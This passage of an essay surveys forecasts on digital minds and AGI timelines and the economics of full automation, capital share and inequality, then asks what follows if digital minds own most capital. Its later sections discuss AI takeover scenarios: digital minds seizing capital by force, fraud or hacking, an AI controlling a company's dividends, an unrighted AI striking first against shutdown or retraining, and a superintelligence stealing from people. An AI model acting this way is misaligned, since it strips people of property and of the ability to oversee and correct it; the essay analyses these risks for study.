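For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey defined "digital mind" narrowly as a computer system capable of subjective experience. Respondents were to count only systems whose capacity for welfare (the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally) was at least roughly that of a typical human.

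The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will eventually create one. The median probability that one would exist by 2025 was 4.5%, rising to 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by the end of the century. Most respondents doubted that digital minds would come before AGI, with a median probability of 27.5%. Many mentioned the risk of a catastrophe happening before anyone creates a digital mind, which lowers the probabilities for later dates most.

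Caviola and Saad then asked how quickly the digital population would grow. Respondents estimated how many years after the first digital mind it would take for all digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a given number of humans. The survey used welfare capacity rather than a count of minds because it is unclear where one digital mind ends and another begins.

| Combined welfare capacity equal to | Median answer | Mean, leaving out "never" |
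|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 498 years |

The means are much higher because a few people expected growth to take centuries or millennia. All the answers assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040. As one respondent pointed out, if somebody builds one that soon, digital minds are probably easy to make, so more should follow quickly. The medians apply only to that case, and most respondents thought digital minds more likely than not to arrive after 2040 or never.

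The figures Finnveden and colleagues used for the cost of surveillance give a rough check on the last row. If each of a trillion minds needed as much computing power as a human brain, running them in 2022 would have cost almost 900 times the world's output. After two decades, the cost would be about 24 times 2022 output if prices fell at the slowest rate they considered, and about 1% of it at the fastest. The forecast of a trillion therefore depends heavily on computing continuing to get much cheaper.

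If this forecast came true while there were still about eight billion people, digital minds would have over 99% of the combined human and digital capacity for welfare. Five years earlier, when their capacity equaled that of one billion people, their share would have been 11%. These shares measure capacity for welfare, not how well digital minds would fare. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median forecast for digital minds' overall welfare after ten years was 5, and a fifth of those who answered expected it to be negative.

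Caviola and Saad also asked what share of all digital welfare would come from "super-beneficiaries" ten years after the first digital mind. Super-beneficiaries are digital minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. They might have far more intense experiences than people, or many more per second. The median answer was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1%, and the most common answer was 0%.

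Super-beneficiaries could account for 7.5% of welfare even if they were very rare. If each had exactly 1,000 times the capacity for welfare of an ordinary digital mind, and welfare were proportional to capacity, about one in 12,000 digital minds would need to be a super-beneficiary. One in 1,000 would account for half. Some respondents therefore thought that super-beneficiaries would contribute either almost nothing or almost everything, which makes the median a poor summary of the responses. Others doubted that the idea of 1,000 times human welfare made sense.

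### Who answers, and what they are asked

Caviola and Saad say that their sample probably has too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. People who think digital minds are impossible rarely take an hour-long survey about them, and most respondents reported some connection to communities such as effective altruism or AI safety. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among both AI specialists and digital-minds researchers, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven.

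Caviola and Saad compare their survey of 67 respondents with a larger one by Dreksler and colleagues, who asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public how likely it is that AI systems with subjective experience will exist by 2034. The median answers were 25% and 30% respectively, similar to those in the smaller survey. This makes it less likely that selection made the 67 respondents unusual, but it doesn't show that any of the three groups can tell whether a computer is conscious.

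The answers a survey offers also affect its results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of American attitudes to AI and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% took it, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 42% of the public predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The two results are compatible, because people can worry about something and still expect it to turn out well, but headlines based on each would give very different impressions.

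The Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* criticises an earlier question that made people choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no "none of these" option. Someone who thought AI would stall had to choose "slow", even if that scenario described far more progress than they expected. The Institute also revised its report after critics found that it had mishandled a question about how panelists would later judge AI progress.

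Growth forecasts can depend heavily on the method. When Karger and colleagues asked the public to forecast growth directly, the answer was about 2.5%. Sacher and colleagues instead asked about AI's abilities, its adoption and the time it saves, then put each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model. The median American's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Few of the Americans would probably have given 5.4% as their own forecast. Using one model for everyone also hides any disagreement about how AI's abilities turn into growth, and Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about this.

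### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecast dates for AGI have moved much earlier. Caviola and Saad report that in 2016 AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at all tasks by 2061. In a 2023 survey, the date for a similar milestone was 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025.

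*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* follows individual forecasters and finds that they mostly brought their predicted dates for AGI forward in 2023 and 2024, pushed them back in 2025, and brought them forward again in early 2026. These reversals suggest that forecasters respond strongly to each year's news. A steady trend would have suggested that they were responding too slowly to the evidence, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should revise their forecast now.

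Predictions about AI's near-term abilities can be checked sooner. METR measures the length of software tasks, in hours of human expert work, that AI can complete 80% of the time. When the Institute's survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that forecasters had expected over about eight months happened in less than three weeks.

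This is only one benchmark. It is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates for AGI are too late, but it is little evidence about whether the economists' growth forecasts are too low, since Kokotajlo's record shows that a person can be right about the technology and wrong about society. Nobody can check the growth forecasts until 2030 at the earliest. The forecast of a 4.5% chance of a digital mind by 2025 may never be checked, because there is no agreed test for subjective experience.

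### The question about the long run

None of these surveys includes a question directly about whether the arrival of superintelligence would determine long-run outcomes. The closest question, from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, farming at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, and both groups had raised their estimates since the summer of 2025.

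A permanent world government run by machines would surely count as level 10, so the experts presumably think there is at most about an 11% chance that one will exist by 2040. But 2040 is ten years before their median date for AGI. The scale also measures the size of a change, not whether it could have gone differently or how long it will last. Farming is at level 9, but it left most questions of value open. A less dramatic technology might settle more of them if it determined which country wrote the rules for everything that came later.

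Two other surveys address related questions. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how society would change if AI greatly sped up AI research. Caviola and Saad suggest that the period after AGI may be an especially good time to improve digital minds' prospects, since their respondents expected such minds to arrive and multiply then. They infer this influence from answers about timing, and the inference doesn't show that the effects would last.

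The missing number, the chance that AGI would settle much of the long-run future if it came, makes a large difference. Suppose one person puts it at 5% and another at 50%. Using the panel's 80% chance of AGI this century, the first gets a 4% chance that AGI will arrive this century and do so, and the second gets 40%. More precise dates for AGI would hardly narrow that gap. MacAskill's estimate that a third of the variance will disappear this century is meant to be something like the missing number, but it is one person's judgement.

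Asking a panel of experts whether superintelligence would be pivotal for the long-run future would show how much they disagree, but nobody has a track record of predicting what will last for a million years. Forecasters could do better on the steps that the lock-in argument requires, because people now alive could check the answers. For example, they could forecast whether any developer will be able to demonstrate what goals its systems have, whether one country will gain a lead of more than a year in AI, or whether an army will be able to fight without human soldiers.

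## What happens to skills, wages and inequality when machines can do all work

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected 55% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050 even if AI advanced very rapidly. They could be right about that but wrong about how much income will go to workers. Most people live on wages, and employers pay wages because they need workers to produce things. If machines could do all the work, nearly all income might go to whoever owned the machines.

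The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that full automation would lead there. They define full automation as a state in which machines are plentiful and can make everything people value, or a close substitute.

### Why more machines have raised wages

Their essay revisits *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt it. The rich save more of their income, and they earn better returns because they can hire better advisers. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because tools were worth little without workers to use them. As capital accumulates under those conditions, each extra machine adds less, so returns fall, while each hour of work becomes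 more valuable.

They compare capital owners to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. Any one of them can earn more by digging another oasis. But if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, and they end up poorer as a group.

Whether capital owners share that fate depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ. If σ is constant, then:

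capital income / labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

K is capital, L is labour and c is a constant. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold while technology stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the power is −1, the ratio falls to 0.005, and capital's share drops to about 0.5%. If σ is 2, the power is one half, the ratio rises to 5, and capital's share rises to about 83%.

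| Elasticity of substitution | Total output | Wages | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 33% |
| 2 | 16 times | 4 times | 83% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 34 times | unchanged | 98% |

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. When σ is 2, workers' share falls from two-thirds of income to a sixth, but total income is 16 times as large, so their wages quadruple. Their wages are higher than when σ is 0.5, even though they then receive almost all income.

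Most estimates of σ are below one. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and puts the long-run figure between 0.45 and 0.87. In the example, those values would cut capital's share to between 0.2% and 20%. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues) collects 3,186 estimates with an average of 0.9, which falls to 0.3 after corrections for publication bias and weaknesses in method.

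Capital's actual share hasn't collapsed like this. In rich countries it has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, because demand for capital has grown along with supply as new inventions let each worker use more machines. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which Trammell and Patel count as further evidence that labour has been the scarce input. If a firm had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better, so inventors would concentrate on the robots instead.

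Piketty's contrary evidence was that capital's share of income dipped in Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, even though both had less capital relative to output. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital heavily at the time, and that the pattern reverses in one analysis that excludes housing and adjusts for depreciation and prices.

Their argument is stronger, but all of the evidence comes from machines that needed people somewhere in the supply chain. This evidence explains why Engels' pause ended, but it can't show what σ will be once machines can build and run other machines. There is no clear sign of a change yet. Haver Analytics reports that labour's share of US private non-farm business income fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but the further fall many people expect from AI had not happened by early 2026.

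### What a skill would be worth

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out where wages would settle if computers could do any job, including physical work, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power kept growing. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, is supplementary, and growth can continue without more of it.

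In Restrepo's model machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. A person who does such work saves the economy the computing power that a machine would have needed for the same job, and competition sets the wage at the value of that saving:

wage = A × c

Here c is the computing power needed to replace the worker, and A is the output that one unit of computing power can produce. People in supplementary jobs that are not automated earn less than this formula gives, because at a higher wage automating their jobs would be profitable.

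Human capital would therefore keep some value, but that value would depend on how much computing power it took to replace a worker. If replacing a tax adviser took half as much computing power as replacing a plumber, the adviser would earn half as much, however long each had trained. Studying would raise a person's pay only if it increased the computing power needed to replace them.

Finnveden and colleagues priced one brain's worth of computing at $10 an hour in 2022, falling at least sixfold per decade. At that rate, a worker whom this much computing could replace would earn under $2 an hour by 2032. This would be less disastrous than it sounds, because computers in Restrepo's economy produce everything else as well, so other prices would fall too.

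He argues that workers as a group can't lose from AGI. If 1% of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked as they did before, they would produce what they earned before AGI. If the economy is efficient, this move can't raise total output, so those workers must have been producing, and earning, at least that much outside the zone.

The argument assumes an economy with no inputs except labour. Real workers in such a zone would need land and energy, and the machine economy might outbid them for both. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails in that case, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of scarce inputs. The danger is greatest with food. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Paul Crowley, who asks why anyone would employ him if a machine did his job better for less than it costs him to eat. The proof also concerns total wages, so many individuals could lose even if it holds.

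Employers might also decide that hiring people is too much trouble. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare Restrepo's idea to the possibility of useful exchange between people and ants. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel said that firms would organise production around machines that think thousands of times faster than people. One human in the process could slow down everything else, cancelling the benefit of hiring them.

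In the model, labour's share of income can't exceed the share of the world's computing power that comes from human brains. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a brain performs 10¹⁶ or more. Eight billion brains would perform at least 8 × 10²⁵, or 80,000 times as many as the computers. An AGI that needed a brain's worth of computing for each job would barely reduce labour's share at first. The share would collapse later, as people built more computers or found ways to do each job with less computing. If computing power reached the long-run limit Restrepo cites, 10⁵⁴ operations a second, labour's share would be less than one part in 10²⁶.

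How workers fare during the transition to full automation depends on what limits it. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a job gradually and its workers have time to move to other work. If firms have plenty of computing power but need better algorithms, wages can drop suddenly when firms automate the last task that a group of workers could do. Meanwhile, workers whose tasks machines can't yet do would earn a large premium, which makes it hard to know what to study.

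Slow automation can hurt workers too. Imas said in the interview with Patel that American telephone companies took about twenty years to automate their operators' jobs. The operators found other work, but mostly at lower pay.

### Goods that people want from people

Some customers would still want a human singer or nurse. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls such work the relational sector and expects it to grow as people get richer. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and under 2% do now, because people could eat only so much and spent their extra income on other things. He cites an estimate that rising incomes account for over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors and changes in relative prices account for the rest.

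Imas also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21% more. This is decent evidence that people value a human origin, though we can infer little from it about whether they will prefer humans for services such as dental cleaning.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep labour's share high. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is:

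10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human services only one. If L stays at 1 and prices match the satisfaction that one more unit of each would add, people receive 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Once everyone has more machine-made goods than they can enjoy, those goods become almost free and nearly all spending goes to human services.

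Trammell doubts that this will happen. Beaches and other natural resources will also stay scarce. People may never feel they have spent enough on armies or lawsuits, because each side wants to outspend the other. Human services also take time to enjoy, and if machine-made experiences become far better, people may not want the human version even for free.

His best argument is that people invent new things to buy as they get richer. In the interview he imagined a Mongolian economist in 1400 wrongly predicting that people would soon have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Trammell makes the same point in a reply on Imas's blog, where he says that new products seem to have offset the shift towards human services that greater wealth alone would have caused. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1% of American GDP, and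 wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison. A doctor whose paperwork and diagnoses were automated might still have a job delivering news and comforting patients. The relational sector could therefore be much larger, since it would include a good part of health care and teaching. But he claims only that labour's share will remain substantial, not that it will hold steady. Both economists say the outcome could go either way, and Imas complains that nobody has collected data on what customers would pay to keep a person involved.

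Even if consumers did want mostly human services, a few very rich investors who wanted ever more machines, whether to explore space or just to have the machines, could account for most spending. Trammell and Patel think such people exist.

### Whether capital's share would reach one

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would reach 100%. People save only if the return makes up for waiting, which he puts at 3% to 5% a year, and for the value their machines lose. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, capital has to earn about 33% a year. Once extra machines would earn less than that, people stop adding more, perhaps when capital's share is 70% or 80%. The share can reach 100% only if the return stays above the required level forever.

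He is right that a high elasticity doesn't guarantee this. But his point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks, because machines lose value quickly when newer ones are cheaper or better. Suppose the price of a robot falls by 25% a year and each robot keeps earning the same rent. The owner of an old robot loses a quarter of its value each year, which raises the return needed to offset that loss, but someone who invests a year later gets a third more rent for each dollar.

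Shortages of land or energy are a better reason to expect returns to fall. Such shortages wouldn't necessarily help workers, because the income would go to whoever owned the land and energy. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to take a growing share of income, and perhaps eventually all of it, as machines fill up the available space.

### Who owns the machines

A high capital share would make incomes roughly as unequal as wealth, and wealth is very unequally distributed. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures for the United States.

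| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Shares in public companies | over 0.9 |

The highest Gini coefficient on record for income in any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. At present most of them can work, so human capital is the one valuable asset nearly everybody has.

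The kind of wealth people own matters as well as the amount. Among the poorer half of Americans, about half of all wealth is in housing, and ordinary houses don't help make chips or robots. The richest 1% own 54% of the public shares that American households hold, while the poorer half own 1%. Start-ups that build AI and robots may gain most, and for a long time only their founders, staff and large investors can own shares in them.

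Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing after this first large jump. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and two families start out equally rich, with no other income. If one saves half of what it earns and the other saves a quarter, their wealth grows by 10% and 5% a year. The first family is about ten times as rich as the second after 50 years, and about a hundred times as rich after a century. In today's economy, saving by the rich eventually lowers their returns and raises other people's wages, but under full automation it would do neither.

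Better returns for the rich would have the same effect as higher saving. Trammell and Patel note that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell sounded less worried by the June 2026 interview, where he said that ordinary people can already invest in most of the economy and guessed that this would get easier. If he is right, the spiral depends mainly on saving.

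### Countries without machines

For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers who produced little, and could make them far more productive by importing existing machines and methods from elsewhere. If production no longer needs workers, having a lot of them is no advantage. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' relative incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. If one country's people own ten times as much capital per head as another's, and both reinvest at the same rate, the ratio stays at ten to one however rich both become.

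Foreigners could build automated factories in poor countries, but the profits would go abroad. Natural resources would help a few places, such as the Gulf states, where American firms already build data centres because energy is plentiful. But resources bring in only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

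Trammell and Imas suggest that poor countries buy shares in the world economy while they still earn money from labour. Trammell would also keep spending on training people, in case AGI takes a long time to arrive. Imas sees some hope in open models, which anyone can download and run. If these stay only months behind the best models, AI might spread as widely as electricity did and benefit its users more than its makers. That would help poor countries become more productive, but it would not give them the data centres and robots to run the models on, and in a fully automated economy the income goes to the owners of data centres and robots.

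### The dispute over taxing capital

Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme. They admit that, by reducing saving, the tax would also slow growth in a fully automated economy. In the earlier example, such an economy saves 20% of its output and grows by 11% a year. If the tax reduced saving to 15%, growth would fall to 7%, and after 50 years the economy would be about a sixth of the size it would have been without the tax.

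Investors could also move capital abroad by building new factories there, without shipping existing ones. If capital earns 5% a year, an investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into one needs around a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. If capital earns 100%, it takes less than a year. If only one country taxed capital, it would quickly lose much of its tax base, and a tax haven could grow so large that nobody dared to impose sanctions on it.

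Albrecht's objection applies even if every country cooperates, because savers can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax and the government takes half of all capital income. They will invest only in machines that earn at least 10%, so workers will have fewer machines to work with and will earn less. In this model, wages eventually fall by at least as much as the tax raises, so workers lose even if the government gives them all the revenue.

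He and his opponents are describing different stages of automation. His result depends on machines making workers more productive, as they do now and would for much of the transition. In Restrepo's final economy, wages depend on what it costs to replace a worker. An extra data centre does not raise them, so a tax that discouraged building one would slow growth without cutting wages. Introducing Trammell and Patel's tax at a high rate would therefore be a mistake today, but less of a mistake, if one at all, after full automation.

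Mowshowitz adds that people could live very well on the revenue from a small tax. In the earlier example with σ at 2, output rises 16-fold, so 5% of it would equal 80% of the original economy. He doesn't mind if somebody else owns a galaxy, as long as he has plenty himself and the owner can't turn wealth into power over him. Patel objects to the inequality itself. This disagreement about values affects policy, because guaranteeing everyone a good income takes far less redistribution than keeping wealth roughly equal.

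Other taxes might do less damage. In a note added to the essay in January 2026, Trammell says a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But it would let ownership become completely concentrated, which matters if wealth brings power. A tax on land and natural resources can't drive them abroad, but at present it could raise only about 5% of income. Trammell and Patel also favour taxing large inheritances, because people seem to care less about the money they leave behind than about the money they will spend, and about half of what they leave is money they didn't live long enough to use.

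Governments could instead share out ownership before the transition. Imas worries that people who live on a government payment depend on whoever is in power, and thinks that owning shares would be safer. It is hard to choose which companies to include, since today's leading companies may fail. Trammell suggests that the government could raise money through a broad tax, buy shares on the market and give them to everyone. Starting early would make a large difference, because $10,000 of shares growing at 20% a year would be worth about $380,000 after 20 years. But some people would sell their shares before then, and Trammell and Patel think the law might have to limit how fast people can spend what they and their descendants will live on.

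### How long the pattern of ownership would last

In the past, great fortunes usually shrank. Heirs spent them, foundations gave them away, and before index funds, families struggled to grow their wealth as fast as the economy. New entrepreneurs also kept making fortunes. After full automation, machines that somebody already owned would do the work of entrepreneurs, and a family that spent its capital could never earn it back. Owners who expected this might put their wealth in trusts that forbade heirs to spend it, with AI trustees to enforce the terms. Owners might also live much longer.

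On this basis Trammell and Patel say that nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or their heirs. They then limit this to those who also save the most and take the right amount of risk, which changes the conclusion more than they admit. If the family that saves less in the earlier example started out a thousand times richer, the other would still overtake it in about 150 years. When everyone can earn the same return, who keeps saving matters more in the long run than even very large differences in starting wealth. Starting wealth decides the outcome only if the rich also save the most, or if they can make investments that are closed to everyone else.

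How much risk owners take could also change which of them end up richest. Under the Kelly rule, someone offered a repeated bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning stakes 20% of their wealth each time. Staking everything each time would almost certainly bankrupt them, and their wealth wouldn't grow if they staked nothing. Over a long enough period, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule end up with almost all the wealth.

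All of this assumes that property rights survive. Mowshowitz thinks it is unwise to expect today's property claims to last through the arrival of superintelligence, and he doubts that people would keep owning most of the capital. Governments have often cancelled debts, seized land and taxed the rich heavily, and voters who had lost their wages would have strong reason to ask for such measures again.

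Ownership at the transition would therefore be pivotal only if the distribution became permanent and different owners would use their wealth differently. A very unequal distribution is reversible while some government can still tax the owners, even if that government waits fifty years. It becomes permanent if the owners first gain control of the government or move their capital beyond its reach. The division of star systems that MacAskill describes would be one way to move capital out of reach, since nobody on Earth could easily collect a tax from another star. If all the possible owners would have used their wealth in much the same way, who they were would hardly affect the long-run future, though it would matter a great deal to everyone else.

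## What follows if digital minds own most capital

The rival owners in Trammell and Patel's account are all people. But an AI that could do an investor's job could also invest for itself, if the law allowed this or nobody could prevent it. Digital minds might then come to own most of the world's capital, including the computers they run on.

### How digital minds could become owners

Governments could give digital minds the right to own property. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) explains that a state can make almost anything a legal person, meaning an entity that can own property, make contracts and be sued. Companies are legal persons, and so are some temples in India and a river in New Zealand. AI systems are not legal persons, so in law they are tools that somebody owns.

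States sometimes create legal persons for convenience. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for any damage they caused. Chesterman objects that a manufacturer could then tell victims to sue a machine that owned nothing. A government could answer this objection by requiring the machine to hold assets, so AI systems might first become owners through a liability rule.

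The other reason to recognise something as a legal person is that it deserves recognition. Chesterman thinks a machine would have to show that it experiences the world to qualify, and that no AI system has yet done so. He concludes that states could give AI legal personality but for now should not. He describes an alternative in which AI systems may act for people but never in their own name. An AI could then manage a trillion-dollar fund without owning any of it. He also observes that groups recognised as legal persons have rarely lost that status, which suggests that a government would find it hard to withdraw legal personality from AI after granting it.

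An AI that ran a company might not need legal personhood of its own, because the company is already a legal person and can own property. The shareholders would still own the company. But if they could no longer understand its decisions, or find anyone able to replace the AI, they would have little left except a claim to dividends, and the AI could decide how large those were.

Digital minds could also seize capital by force, fraud or hacking. Or, once they could own anything, they could get most of it just by saving more than people do. Suppose they start with 1% of all capital, which grows at 10% a year, while people's 99% grows at 5%. After t years, the ratio of digital to human capital is:

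(1/99) × (1.10/1.05)ᵗ

This reaches 1 when t is log 99 divided by log (1.10/1.05), or about 99 years.

| Years | Digital minds' share of capital | People's capital compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | the same |
| 50 | 9% | 11 times |
| 99 | 50% | 125 times |
| 150 | 92% | 1,500 times |
| 200 | 99% | 17,000 times |

People have become enormously rich, and nobody has taken anything from anybody. The whole gap in wealth between people and digital minds could come from differences in how much they save, as in the earlier example of two families who earned the same return.

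Starting wealth again matters less than growth rates. If digital minds started with 0.01% of wealth instead of 1%, they would still own half after 198 years. If they started with 1% and their wealth grew at 6% a year while people's grew at 5%, reaching half would take 485 years. At 20% and 10%, which is possible in a fully automated economy, it would take 53. The example assumes that people do nothing about this for a century, though they could save more or tax the digital minds.

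### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the best-known description of an economy full of digital minds. The minds are "ems", copies of particular human brains that run on computers. Hanson assumes that people learn to make ems before they find any other way to build cheap human-level AI.

In Hanson's account, copying determines wages. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and its work brings in $50. A firm can make another copy and gain $49 an hour, and so can its competitors. As they add more copies, each extra hour of work brings in less, until it is worth only slightly more than $1. In a passage quoted by Econlib, an economics site, Hanson compares this to the theory of Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can outgrow output. Human wages rose above subsistence because output grew faster than people could raise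 children, but a firm can copy an em as fast as it can buy computers.

Hanson told MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. They would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, so an eight-hour working day would take 29 seconds. Most would be temporary copies that did a few hours' work and then ended or retired.

People can't compete with such workers, so all of them have to retire quickly. But Hanson expects people as a group to be rich and to get richer fast, because they start out owning the land, buildings and companies that the em economy needs. At the slower end of the range he gave in his earlier essay, the economy would double every month, and $1,000 of assets that kept pace would be worth about $4 million after a year. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *What the Future Holds* that people would then live far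 above subsistence, while a much larger number of machines would earn only enough to survive.

Low wages would also slow ems' accumulation of capital, since a worker that earns only its running costs can't save. A few ems that began with some capital could still follow the path in the table. But most ems would remain poor if those few kept copying themselves and dividing their wealth among the copies. If a trillion digital minds owned half of all capital and eight billion people owned the other half, each mind would have, on average, 1/125 as much as each person.

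The weak point in this scenario is the position of humans. Caplan estimates in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that only about 2% of Hanson's book concerns biological humans, although their comfort depends entirely on whether the ems leave their property alone. They would also need to own property in the first place. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100, mainly because land and energy would limit growth. These are guesses about wages alone, and someone with enough shares or a government payment could live well whatever happened to wages.

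### Bostrom on competing minds

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers what would happen if no single AI took control, and compares human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 but only about 2 million by the early 1950s, once tractors and cars could do their work more cheaply. People are better placed than horses because they own capital. Bostrom agrees with Hanson that even a small share of a vastly larger economy could support everyone in luxury.

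He is less confident that this would last. Wealth per person stays high only if the population grows more slowly than its wealth. If some people wanted as many descendants as possible and could create them by copying digital minds, those descendants would eventually be as poor as Hanson's ems. Only families that limited their numbers would stay rich.

Bostrom also worries about how competition would affect digital workers. An employer could save a digital mind when it was most rested and eager, run a copy for one shift, then delete that copy and start another. The copy's enjoyment would matter to the employer only if it affected the work. Anxious minds may be more productive than happy ones, in which case competition would fill the economy with them.

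The competition among digital minds might not last. One group might later defeat or absorb the rest, producing the singleton that Bostrom feared would come from a sudden breakthrough. Because an economy of many competing owners could lead to a takeover, it is not a safe alternative to one.

### Whether they would respect human property

Hanson is optimistic mainly because ems would share laws and institutions with people. Ems would own property too, and rely on the same courts, banks and contracts to protect it. If they cancelled the property rights of one large group, every other owner would have reason to worry about being next. Similarly, workers today could easily overpower most pensioners, but they don't vote to seize all pensions, partly because they expect to draw pensions themselves.

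This argument holds as long as human and digital wealth are hard to separate. If people and ems held shares in the same companies and lent to the same banks, an attack on human property would also harm ems. But a group can protect its own members' property without protecting outsiders' property. European settlers in North America strictly enforced land titles among themselves, on land they had taken from the people who already lived there. Digital minds would also lack one reason that human workers have to protect pensioners' property, which is that the workers expect to become pensioners themselves.

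In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use a related argument to defend giving AI systems rights. An AI with no rights has little to lose. People can shut it down, retrain it or take whatever it produces, so if its goals differ from theirs, each side has a reason to strike first. An AI that could own property and enforce contracts would expect to gain from future trade, and a war would put those gains at risk.

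In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such freedoms could make AI systems less inclined to deceive people or seize power, but warn that any attempted takeover would start from a stronger position. Both points seem right. Property rights would make cooperation more attractive to an AI, but they would also let it accumulate the means to stop cooperating. The table above suggests how much it could accumulate.

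MacAskill and Moorhouse think political rights raise a further problem, because one vote for each AI would give most power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. If a mind with $1 million made 999 copies of itself, the group would have 1,000 votes but still only $1 million. Governments could therefore grant economic rights without giving power to the fastest copiers, at least until wealth began to buy political influence.

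### When taking beats trading

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) models when a superintelligence would trade with people and when it would steal from them. He assumes that it cares nothing for human welfare and wants something that people own, which in his example is zinc for making paperclips.

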